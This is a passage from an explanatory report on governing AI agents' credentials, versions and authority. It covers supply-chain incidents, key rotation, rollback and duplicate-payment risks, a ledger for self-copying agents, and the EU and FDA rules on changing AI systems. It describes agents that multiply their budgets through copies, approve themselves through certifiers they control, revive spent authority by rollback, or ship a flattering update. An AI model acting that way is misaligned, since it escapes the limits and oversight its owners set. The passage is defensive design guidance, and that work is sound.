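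The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on. On 11 February Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that none of the earlier tokens was still valid. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, eight days after the rotation, somebody used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

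The damage was small. The new version changed only the version number of the last genuine one and added an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that Cline's users hadn't asked for. It stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. But whoever published the new version could have put anything in it, and Cline learned that the token still worked only because someone used it in public.

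A single harmless request to npm with the exposed token would have revealed the mistake on 9 February. The dashboard showed only the tokens tracked on that page, not whether the exposed token still worked. Cline now requires staff to test that the old credential no longer works and to match its fingerprint, a short value that identifies a key, before they count a rotation as complete. The anonymous warning should also have prompted such a test. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

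Two months before the incident, GitHub, which runs npm, revoked an older kind of token across the whole registry. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) describes two-hour sessions for developers who log in by hand. Automated release jobs could still use stored access tokens, including ones that skip two-factor authentication, so the change did not rule out a token like Cline's.

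Cline has since moved its npm releases to OIDC and keeps no long-lived npm tokens. This would have prevented the February failure, because there would have been no old token to forget. But TanStack used the same arrangement, and its attacker got in through poisoned shared storage. Cline has also stopped its release jobs from using shared storage, which may matter as much as the move to OIDC.

### Trivy: new keys exposed by an old one

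Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security maintains it, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build their software, often on machines that also hold their passwords and keys.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub and stole a powerful access token. The maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials. Their advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), states that this rotation was "not atomic", meaning they did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The rotation took a few days, and during that time the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

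Suppose the shop does the same after a theft. On Monday it stores a new payment token in its secret store. On Tuesday the thief reads that token using a stolen administrator token, which the shop doesn't revoke until Wednesday. By Thursday the shop has revoked every old credential, and tests would show that none of them works. But the thief still has the new payment token, which is valid, and the shop's records of the rotation would not reveal this.

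The advisory says only that this could have happened. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) states that the rotation was not comprehensive and that the attacker kept access through credentials that were still valid. The two documents may describe the same failure, or the attacker may have had a credential that the team never replaced. Either way, the attacker returned on 19 March.

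That evening the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A company that asked for a version it had used for years got the attacker's code. The code searched for keys and passwords, sent them to the attacker and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. The malicious version was available for about three hours and the altered labels for about twelve. Most users who had specified the code by its hash were safe, because nobody can redirect a hash to different code.

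Aqua contained the attack, but on 22 March the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software. These stayed up for about ten hours. The same day, the attacker made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first attempt at containment, and it began moving away from long-lived tokens.

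The attackers then appear to have used the keys stolen through Trivy to get into other projects. Microsoft (2026) found that the campaign reached Checkmarx KICS, another security scanner, on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden in April. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications and agents to many companies' language models. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy without locking it to a set version, in an environment that also held the permanent keys for publishing releases. They believe the compromised scanner stole those keys. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, and one of them ran its code every time Python started, even if the user hadn't opened LiteLLM.

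An operator whose agent reached its model through LiteLLM could therefore have had to replace its own keys because another company's scanner team had left a key rotation incomplete three weeks earlier. Dholakia and Jaff report that they deleted or replaced every affected or neighbouring key and paused new releases. They also began moving to short-lived credentials and separating the security scan from the release step, which would prevent a compromised scanner from reaching the publishing keys.

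### Emergency rotation

Planned rotation suits a key that nobody has stolen, because the overlap when both the old and new keys work keeps refunds running but would also give a thief more time. After a theft, the owner should revoke the stolen key first and accept an outage.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had credentials leaked on 11 May 2026 when malicious code from the TanStack packages ran on its build machines. The company replaced every credential it believed was involved but missed one. Starting on 14 May, an attacker used that credential to copy all of Grafana's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

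Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the theft at 17:39 UTC on 16 May. By 21:10 it had suspended every application connected to its GitHub account, including those with no sign of compromise. About 26 hours later, it finished replacing or suspending the credentials that the attacker might have reached. It then stopped all non-critical code changes for more than eight days while staff checked for tampering. Mandiant, an outside security firm, found no evidence that anyone had altered the code that Grafana delivers to users.

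Testing old credentials would not have helped Grafana after the first rotation, because nobody can test a credential that is missing from the list. Suspending every credential of the same kind is cruder and more disruptive, but it works even when the list is incomplete. The shop could reduce the disruption by deciding in advance who may stop the refund agent and how staff would pay urgent refunds by hand.

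The order of the steps also matters. If a thief had gained access to the machine that runs the refund agent, the shop could work in this order.

1. Disconnect the machine from the network without turning it off, and copy the evidence from it.
2. Revoke whatever can read or issue other secrets. For the shop, that means the administrator account for the secret store, the account that deploys new versions and the key that signs certificates.
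3. Revoke the tokens that those credentials could reach, such as the ones for payments, email and the order database, without waiting for replacements.
4. Try each old credential and confirm that it fails.
5. Create new credentials on a machine that the thief never reached, and restart the agent.

With enough people, the shop could do the second and third steps at the same time, and it shouldn't leave a payment token working while it looks for an administrator's password. But it must not store any new secret until it has finished the second step, or it would repeat the mistake that may have let Trivy's attacker back in.

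Revoking a stolen key before removing the malware that stole it can destroy data. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the malware that spread through TanStack checked every 60 seconds whether the token it had stolen still worked, and deleted the developer's home directory if the owner had revoked it. VentureBeat reports the same warning from the security firm Wiz. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, recommends isolating the computer, preserving the evidence and removing the malware before replacing any keys. It recommends replacing the npm token first, because the malware uses it to spread.

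This advice protects the files on the infected computer, but the thief may already have a copy of the token elsewhere. A few minutes' delay is probably worthwhile for a developer's laptop full of unsaved work. But the shop can rebuild the refund agent's server from the manifest, and each minute the payment token stays live could cost the shop money. If the shop can't isolate the server at once, it should revoke the token anyway and accept losing the server's files.

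### Policies signed with the old key

Rotating a key can also stop an agent whose own tokens are still valid. The shop's gateways accept only policies with a valid signature, so changing the signing key affects every policy the shop signed with the old one.

agent-bom's *Runtime Operations*, the manual for a self-hosted security tool for agents, describes how this happens. Each of the tool's gateways keeps a signed copy of its policy on disk, so that it can start even when it can't reach the central server. When it starts, it checks the copy with its current key. It refuses to run if the signature is missing, if somebody has altered the policy, or if a different key produced the signature.

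Suppose the shop gives its gateways a new key at 2 p.m. and the central server fails at 3 p.m. A gateway that restarts at 4 p.m. finds only a copy of the policy signed with the old key, so it rejects the copy and shuts down, and refunds stop. This happens even though the policy is correct and nobody has tampered with anything. Gateways are designed to reject the old signature because they can't distinguish an innocent one from one that a thief made with a stolen key.

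According to the manual, the operator should change the key only while the central server is reachable, then restart each gateway so that it fetches the policy and signs it again with the new key. The operator should rely on the stored copies only after this is done. If a gateway has already shut down, the operator restores the connection, deletes the old copy and its signature, and restarts the gateway.

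In agent-bom the gateway holds the private key and signs its own copy, so the signature protects against someone who can change the file but can't read the key. An attacker who took over the gateway could sign any policy. Open Policy Agent is safer in this respect because each gateway holds only a public key. In a planned rotation there, the shop could give the gateways the new public key alongside the old one, sign the current policies again, confirm that each gateway had loaded them, and then remove the old public key.

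Re-signing the policies is risky, because a looser rule slipped into the batch would get a valid signature. The signer should compare each policy's hash with the one the approver saw, and leave out policies the shop no longer uses. Once the gateways stop trusting the old key, an attacker can no longer use an earlier, looser refund rule unless someone has re-signed it with the new key.

If a thief has the policy-signing key, the shop can't let the old and new keys overlap. It has to remove the old public key from every gateway at once, and any gateway without a newly signed policy must stop paying refunds. An auditor will still need the old public key to check last year's policies, so the shop should archive it somewhere that no gateway loads trusted keys from.

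## What happens to authority when an agent is copied, replaced or rolled back?

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, by Zhu and Wang, gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units of money and makes two improved copies of itself. A reviewer checks each copy separately and approves it because it stays within the original limit, but together the copies can now spend 200. A ceiling on each agent's authority doesn't prevent this increase in the total.

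If the shop starts a second refund agent to handle extra requests before Christmas, and each agent keeps its own daily total, the most the shop can lose in a day rises from $2,000 to $4,000 without anyone approving the increase. The payment service could prevent this by keeping a single total for both agents, but that would not solve the problem for permissions and approvals.

### Five more ways to gain authority

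Zhu and Wang describe five other failures in which each step looks acceptable by itself. The examples below apply them to the refund agent.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Copies combine their permissions | One copy may read orders and another may email outside addresses. Neither can leak an order alone, but they can if the first passes its data to the second |
| A cancelled permission survives | The shop revokes the agent after a fraud. A copy on a machine that was switched off starts a week later and presents an approval that still looks valid |
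| Two versions are active at once | The new version starts, the server crashes before the old one stops, and both pay refunds |
| A rollback revives spent authority | The shop restores yesterday's files, and the agent gets back a budget it has already spent |
| An agent approves itself | Two certifiers approve the new version, but both are programs that the agent controls |

Nobody can detect these failures by examining one agent at a time, so Zhu and Wang propose a ledger, outside the agents' reach, that records every version along with its parent, remaining budget and permissions. The gateway checks the ledger before every payment.

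### Dividing a budget between copies

The ledger divides authority between copies instead of duplicating it. Let G be the budget that the owners granted, S the total that all versions have spent under that grant, and bᵢ the amount that active version i may still spend. The ledger allows a change only if:

S + Σbᵢ ≤ G

If the agent in the example has spent 25 of its 100 units, its copies can have at most 75 between them, for example 50 and 25. When a copy spends 10 units, its remaining budget b falls by 10 and total spending S rises by 10, so the sum stays the same. Retiring a version removes its b but leaves its spending in S, so nobody can recover a spent budget by replacing the agent that spent it. A separate cap limits how much all the active versions together may hold at any moment, and it still applies if the owners issue a new grant.

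The ledger retires the original agent in the same step that activates its copies, so the shop would end up with two new agents sharing one budget.

To stop copies of an agent from combining their permissions, Zhu and Wang define a permission as a complete action, such as emailing an order's details to the customer who placed it. One agent must hold permission for the whole action, even if several agents worked on it. To enforce this rule, the gateway must trace where the data came from, which is hard once a language model has rewritten it.

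Their prototype is cruder and doesn't let two active versions hold the same permission. That prevents duplication, but it would also stop the shop from running two identical refund agents. The shop would have to create separate permissions, such as one for refunds in Europe and another for refunds in America. The theory allows a fixed number of agents to share a permission, but the prototype doesn't implement this.

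*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness from Amazon that handles budgets in a similar way. An agent lends part of its budget to each agent it creates, and the harness blocks any loan larger than the lender has left. A new agent also starts with no more permissions than its parent. L3M's budget counts model calls, so the shop would still need to track money separately.

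### Replacing one version with another

A replacement in Zhu and Wang's protocol goes through these steps.

1. Somebody proposes a new version, possibly the agent itself. The ledger records its manifest, the version it would replace and a new serial number. The candidate stays in quarantine, where it can run but can't make payments.
2. A certifier approves that exact candidate. The ledger rejects the approval if the certifier and the proposer are under the same control.
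3. The ledger reserves the old version's remaining authority for the candidate. If the old version has $600 left, the candidate can get at most $600. The old version can't make new payments while the reservation lasts, because it could spend money already set aside for its successor.
4. The ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single commit, a change that either happens completely or not at all.
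5. Before each payment, the gateway checks that the version is active, that nobody has revoked it or any of its ancestors, and that it has the permission and the money.

The single commit prevents two versions from paying refunds at once, because every new payment falls either before or after it. If the gateway approves a refund just before the commit and pays it just after, the refund still counts as the old version's spending. If the agent resends an identical request with the same request number, the gateway returns the original receipt and doesn't pay again.

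Refunds stop between the third and fourth steps. The pause should be short because the tests are already complete. But reservations in the prototype don't expire, so a crash during the pause could presumably block refunds until somebody intervened.

Revoking a version also stops its descendants, as with Zou and colleagues' identity cards. Each version's record includes marks for all its ancestors, and revoking a version adds its mark to a permanent list that the gateway checks. The copy that was switched off for a week doesn't need to receive a message, because its first payment request will fail. Ordinary replacement adds nothing to the list, so a successor keeps working after its parent retires.

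### Why a rollback counts as a new version

A hash of an agent's files identifies the software but not the authority it had when it ran. If the shop restored January's files in June and the ledger treated the result as January's agent, the agent would regain its old approvals and whatever budget it had in January. The ledger therefore computes each version's identifier from more than the files:

identifier = hash(grant, serial number, parent, ancestors, manifest hash)

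In slightly simplified terms, a version restored by a rollback can have the same manifest hash as the earlier version, but it has a new serial number, and its parent is the version it replaces. Its identifier is therefore different, so approvals issued to the earlier version don't match it.

Suppose the refund agent's new version has paid out $1,400 by 3 p.m., when staff notice that it accepts obviously false claims. They roll it back. If the agent's saved state includes the day's total and the shop restores a copy from before opening time, the total returns to zero. The agent could then pay another $2,000, making $3,400 for the day. With the ledger, the restored version gets:

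$2,000 − $1,400 = $600

That is enough for six full refunds at $100 each. Genuine customers may have to wait because the faulty version wasted the money, but the owners can issue a new grant. Zhu and Wang tested an almost identical case, in which an agent spent 90 of its 100 tokens and its successor could spend only the last ten.

The shop's limit is daily, but a grant in this model never refills, so the shop would probably need a new grant every morning. A rollback follows the ordinary rule that a successor can't have more authority than the version it replaces. If the faulty update had removed the tool for alerting the fraud team, the restored agent would need a new grant to get it back.

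A rollback also needs a fresh approval. The shop could still follow the advice to roll back automatically when a trigger fires by having an independent service approve a version from a short list of well-tested old ones as soon as it is needed. The service could rely on earlier test results, but it would have to issue a new approval each time because the approval must name the new identifier. The restoration itself can still fail, as about one rollback in five did on Qin and colleagues' simulated robot arm.

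### How well the prototype works

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, of which the ledger should allow 14 and deny 18. Twenty-four involve changes to a single agent, such as a new model or a wider permission. The other eight involve replacement, copying, revocation, rollback and self-approval. They ran every case through two interfaces, one that calls the ledger directly and one that sends it messages, and all 64 decisions were correct.

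A separately written checker then reconstructed the decisions from the logs and accepted all 64. The team altered a security-relevant fact in 28 logs and recomputed the hashes so that the logs looked intact, but the checker rejected all 28.

Two further tests examined the switch between versions. In one, the team killed the program at 16 points while it was saving the switch to disk. Exactly one version was active after each restart, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four. In the other, two candidates competed to replace the same agent, and the team tried 32 different orders of events. Exactly one candidate won each time, and the old version's later requests failed.

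The comparison with simpler rules shows when the ledger is worth its trouble.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Trust an agent until its session ends | 14 |
| Require approval again after any change to the files | 18 |
| Apply a fixed ceiling to each version | 29 |
| Revoke an agent along with those it delegated to | 23 |
| Use the full ledger | 32 |

A ceiling on each version did nearly as well as the ledger, mainly because most of the cases involve only one agent. The ceiling got three of the eight cases with more than one agent wrong. A shop that runs one refund agent and replaces it occasionally might therefore need only a ceiling and a spending total kept outside the agent. The ledger matters more for agents that copy or rewrite themselves.

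Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the cases, so the perfect scores show only that the prototype follows its specification. The cases don't appear to include copies that combine their permissions. The simpler rules are also the team's own versions, not real products.

The prototype's biggest gap is that it doesn't authenticate callers. It checks that the named certifier and the proposer are under different control, but not that the request came from that certifier, so anyone who could send commands to the ledger could presumably use a certifier's name. A real deployment would need signatures, which the proofs assume but the prototype doesn't implement. Even with signatures, two certifiers secretly run by the same person would pass as independent.

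The other limits are narrower. The ledger can't merge two agents into one, and its crash tests cover only a ledger saved as a file on one machine, not one spread over several servers. The race tests ran the commands one after another. The manifest lists eight items, including code, model and skills, but has no separate entries for prompts and tools, so the shop would have to add them.

The team also tried the ledger with two public systems for agents that modify themselves, OurArk and Darwin Gödel Machine. The ledger got all 32 decisions right with each system. However, each test used only one descendant, and the researchers wrote the change to the Darwin Gödel Machine agent, so neither test shows the ledger controlling an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself.

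### What a rollback can't undo

The ledger can stop the faulty refund agent from spending more, but the $1,400 is already in customers' accounts. Changes to files can be easier to undo. L3M's harness saves a file's old contents before an agent changes the file with L3M's file tools. To rewind the agent, the harness puts those contents back and adds a marker to the agent's log so that the model no longer sees what happened after the chosen point. It keeps the full log for investigation. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a restored file matches the original exactly, provided that the storage system returns what it saved.

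L3M can't take back anything that has left the machine, such as code sent to another server or a request to a website, so it rates each tool by how far its effects can be undone. Some tools change nothing, and others make changes that the harness can reverse. A third group makes changes that the harness can reverse for the agent, but that others may already have seen. The effects of the rest can't be undone.

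By default, an agent can use a tool without review if the tool's effects can be undone or if a person has limited its reach in advance. For example, an agent may send code to an approved server without review, even though nobody can recall the code afterwards. Similarly, a refund tool with a $100 limit might need no review. That is reasonable if the shop can afford to lose the money, but the shop should decide this when it sets the limit, because it can't rely on a rollback to recover the money later.

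The team measured how much restricting agents in this way lowered their performance on 37 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, using Claude Opus 5. L3M scored 27.0% with only the tools that need no review, about a third less than the 41.7% it scored when the agent also had an unreviewed command line. Claude Code scored 59.5% with its permission checks off, but the team had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

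In L3M, a second model reviews every use of the command line, and the agent can defend its action or choose another. A person decides only if the two still disagree. The success rate was 40.5% when the system automatically approved unresolved cases and 43.2% when it rejected them, both too close to the 41.7% without review to show a real difference. Review added about 85% more model calls, but only 2.4% of reviewed actions would have needed a person. People would get far fewer requests than in products that ask about most actions, which should help with approval fatigue.

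### Paying twice after a restart

Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Many harnesses save copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints, so the agent can resume after a crash. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $90 and crashes before it saves a record of the payment. When it restarts from the last checkpoint, its state shows the refund as unpaid, so it pays the customer again.

Saving the record of a refund before paying it doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps would leave a record of a refund that the customer never got. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the record, then let the harness recover. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

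The researchers forced each crash at the worst moment, so these figures don't show how often agents pay twice. In 40 of 1,735 runs of more ordinary benchmark tasks, they found that a restored agent had lost track of an outside action. Few of those tasks involved outside actions, so the rate could be higher for an agent that makes payments all day.

Payment services usually prevent duplicates by paying only once for each reference number. But a language model may write its request differently after a restart. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with a simulated bank that used such numbers. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint, because it made up a new number each time. It made none in the ten trials that didn't restore one. The team also reviewed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes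 effect only once.

The shop can avoid this by having its gateway create the reference number from the customer's claim, so the number stays the same whatever the model writes. The number should identify the claim and not just the order, because one parcel may contain two damaged items. Zheng and colleagues propose having another model compare each new request with a log of earlier ones, but they haven't built this, and the second model could also make mistakes.

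Approvals can return in the same way. A manager might approve one unusually large refund, and a checkpoint taken after the approval but before the payment would still contain that approval. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only an approval's signature accepted a used approval both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The shop should keep that list, like the day's total, where restoring the agent can't change it.

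A restored agent may also act on old information. If the shop restores Monday's state on Wednesday, the agent won't remember that staff marked an account as fraudulent on Tuesday. Wu and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's restored state and the outside world in 198 of their 1,735 runs. Saving the whole machine prevented inconsistencies inside it, but the outside world had still changed. The agent should therefore recheck facts such as an account's status before it makes a payment.

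Few designs address what happens to an agent's authority when it is copied, replaced or rolled back. The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It argues that recovery should follow the same rule as any other change, so that it never gives an agent more authority.

### Making up for what the agent did

When nobody can undo an action, the owner may be able to make up for it with another. Database engineers call this compensation. To handle long jobs that fail partway, they divide each job into small steps and pair each step with an action that reverses its effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents. It requires policy writers to classify every action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and the policy must explicitly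 authorize any non-compensable action. The shop's list might look like this.

| Action | What could make up for it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an order as refunded | Removing the mark | Compensable |
| Changing the address of a parcel still in the warehouse | Changing it back | Compensable |
| Paying a refund | Asking the customer to return the money | Partly compensable |
| Emailing a customer the wrong decision | Sending a correction | Partly compensable |
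| Sending one customer's details to another | Nothing can make the recipient forget them | Non-compensable |

An action's class can also change over time. The shop can correct an address until the parcel leaves, but may have no way to get the parcel back after delivery. The shop could allow for this by holding each address change for an hour before sending it to the warehouse.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on prompts to find the inputs for each compensating action, because a model may invent them. When the shop reverses a refund, ordinary code should therefore take the customer and amount from the payment record. Each receipt in the ledger identifies the version that made the payment, so staff could list every refund the faulty version paid before it was retired. The shop may also need to check what other agents have done since then, because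 reversing the refund alone won't be enough if one of them has already sent a replacement parcel.

### A minimum allowed version

Rolling back removes the latest fault but may bring back an older one. Suppose version 1 of the refund agent let customers write rules into its memory, version 2 fixed this, and version 3 added the address tool. If version 3 misbehaves, the shop can safely return to version 2 but not to version 1.

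An attacker may also deliberately return the agent to an old version, since that version's signature, like an old policy's, stays valid. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation for a system that protects software updates, calls this a rollback attack. The system defends against it by rejecting files older than those already seen. The shop can't adopt that rule unchanged, because the rule would also block the rollbacks the shop needs.

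Android phones use a number that works better for this purpose, called a rollback index. According to Android's *Use Verified Boot*, a phone keeps the index of its most recent version in storage that reveals tampering, and will not start a version with a lower index. Developers raise the index as they find and fix security flaws, according to Android's notes on its startup code. Versions without a security fix between them can therefore share an index, and the shop could number its agent's versions in the same way.

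| Version | Change | Rollback index | May the shop return to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First release | 1 | No |
| 2 | Stops customers from writing rules into memory | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Adds the address tool | 2 | Now in use |

The minimum allowed index here is 2, and the shop has to decide when to raise it. If it raises the minimum on the day it releases a fix and the fixed version is faulty, it can't go back to the earlier version. If it waits, an attacker has more time to restore the flawed version. For a serious flaw, the shop should probably raise the minimum at once and have staff pay refunds by hand if the new version fails. It could also add the fix to an older version and release that as a new one.

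The minimum version number must be stored outside anything a rollback restores, or going back to version 1 would also bring back the old minimum. It also needs protection against unauthorized increases. The Update Framework warns of attackers who push version numbers so high that a system rejects every genuine update. For the shop, a minimum of 9,999 would block every version of the agent and stop refunds.

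Some coding agents already let administrators restrict which versions can run. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) reports that administrators can now set a minimum and maximum version that users can't override, and that Claude Code won't start outside that range. An older setting only prevented updates from installing a version below the minimum, so it presumably didn't stop someone from running an old copy they already had. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar minimum for its command-line agent.

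A limit on the harness doesn't hold the model to one version. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, an organisation that allows "claude-opus-5" also allows later versions such as Opus 5.5, unless it changes another setting. An owner who wants to return to a tested combination therefore has to specify both the harness and the model.

Tools on other companies' servers can also go back to an earlier version. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this as a way around security checks that covered only the newer version. *MCP-38* (2026) recommends locking each tool server to an audited version. The shop's stored hashes of approved tool definitions help here only if the shop deletes the hash of any version it learns is flawed. Otherwise, the gateway would accept the flawed definition again.

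Rolling back an agent can also bring back old keys. A saved copy of the refund agent may contain the payment token it used at the time. If the shop has since revoked that token, the restored agent can't pay anyone. If the shop replaced the token but the old one still works, the rotation was incomplete, and a successful rollback could hide the mistake. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token in Vault, a program for storing secrets, reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database.

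Restoring the list of keys that a gateway trusts is more dangerous. If a thief stole the shop's policy-signing key in March and the shop replaced it, restoring the gateway from a February copy would make the thief's signatures valid again. The shop should keep keys and lists of trusted keys out of its saved copies, and give the restored agent new credentials as it would any new version.

The check may also be faulty. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-29173 Detail* describes a flaw in go-tuf, a version of The Update Framework written in Go. The rollback checks in go-tuf ignored some previously trusted information, so an attacker could get it to install older software with known vulnerabilities. The shop can test its own check by trying to start version 1 in a sandbox, and should repeat the test after restoring a gateway or the ledger.

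## What do laws, standards and surveys say about changing AI systems?

The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on medical devices both contain rules for changing an AI system that is already in use. Both let a maker plan certain changes at the start, without repeating the whole assessment for each one. Neither set of change rules covers an ordinary refund agent. Most of the official guidance written for agents is voluntary, and it goes into more detail about credentials than about who should approve a change.

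### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. *Article 3*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the act's definitions, defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets the requirements for high-risk AI. These include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body.

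A later change is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under the rule reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if it isn't distributed further and its current user keeps using it. The duty can also pass to a new company, because a business that buys a high-risk agent and substantially modifies it counts as the provider under the act. The definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on who made the change, so an unannounced update by a model supplier could presumably count too.

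The act's introductory text is a little stricter than its definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Moving an agent to a different harness would probably count. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, so a provider that replaced the harness, tested the agent thoroughly and found that it still met every requirement could argue that the change was not substantial because it had not affected compliance.

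The act doesn't require a new assessment for changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, which seems to cover an agent that saves notes and acts on them. Stating only that the agent will learn from experience would presumably not be enough, because that doesn't determine any change in advance.

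Suppose the shop lets its refund agent decide which customers may pay in instalments. The agent would then be judging whether people are creditworthy, which the act classifies as high-risk. The act might apply to later changes to the agent as follows.

| Change | Planned in the assessment? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop adjusts the minimum credit score within a documented range | Yes | Accuracy stays within the documented limits | No |
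| The shop rewrites the agent's greeting | No | None on compliance | No |
| A new model turns away many customers who would have paid | No | Accuracy falls below the required level | Yes |
| The shop also uses the agent to screen job applicants | No | The purpose changes | Yes |

The third case is the hardest in practice, because the shop has to test for accuracy to learn whether the change was substantial. A provider that doesn't test can't know whether it needs a new assessment.

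The act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these provisions, and providers will need them most for borderline cases such as a replaced harness. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats substantial modification as one of several kinds of change that can create new duties.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.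 AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

A change can also bring an older system under the act. As adopted in 2024, the act generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the duties began only if its design later changes significantly. A shop that launched its instalment agent in 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for years by leaving the design alone, while a shop that significantly redesigned its agent would have to comply. The rule spares owners from reassessing every old system at once, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the agent safer.

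### Changes approved in advance: the FDA's model

Medical devices have the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer in the United States normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change to a device, which is slow for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make changes that the FDA has already approved, without a separate authorisation for each one (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). The FDA approves the plan as part of the application to sell the device (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

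The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The two examples below are invented. One is for a program that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, and the other shows how the shop could write a similar plan for its higher refund limit.

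| Part of the plan | Brain-scan program | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the model to read images from two more makes of scanner | Raise the refund limit from $100 to $250 in steps of $50 |
| Method | Test on scans the model has never seen, and release only if it finds as many strokes as before with no more false alarms | Test on past claims, then have staff check every refund above the old limit for a month, and stop if they reject more than 2% |
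| Impact | The program might miss strokes on images from the new scanners | Eight bad refunds could use up the daily $2,000, instead of twenty |

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the modifications listed in the plan without a further application. Any other modification is subject to the ordinary rules. For example, the plan for new scanners wouldn't cover changing the brain-scan program to look for tumours as well.

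Such a plan resembles the envelope in Zhang and Zhang's model, which is the owner's list of changes that leave a permission in force. The FDA's version is stronger in one way, because it specifies in advance the test that each change must pass. An agent's owner could add tests to an envelope too. For example, the shop could list "new versions that pass the refund tests with at least the old version's score" instead of "new versions of the same supplier's model".

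The plan can catch only the problems its tests check for. The FDA reviews the method once, then relies on the manufacturer to follow it honestly. If OpenAI had written a similar plan for updates to GPT-4o, the flattering version could still have passed, because no test checked for flattery. A plan also covers only changes that someone can describe beforehand. A manufacturer that controls its own model can realistically do that, but the shop can't predict what its model supplier or a delivery company will change next year.

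FDA staff examine a manufacturer's plan for changes before the device goes on sale. Under the EU AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will instead document their planned changes in an assessment they carry out themselves, so regulators might not discover that a plan is vague or too permissive until they ask to see it.

### NIST's general controls

US federal agencies have long had rules for changing any computer system. They must protect most of their systems with controls chosen from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalogue. Private companies may use it too, and some contracts require it. Four of its controls apply directly to changes to an agent.

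| Control | What it asks for | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration change control (CM-3) | Decide which types of change need control. Review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, approve or reject it, and keep a record | Someone approves the address tool and writes down why |
| Impact analyses (CM-4) | Work out the possible effects on security and privacy before making the change | A reviewer notices that the agent can already find the expensive parcels |
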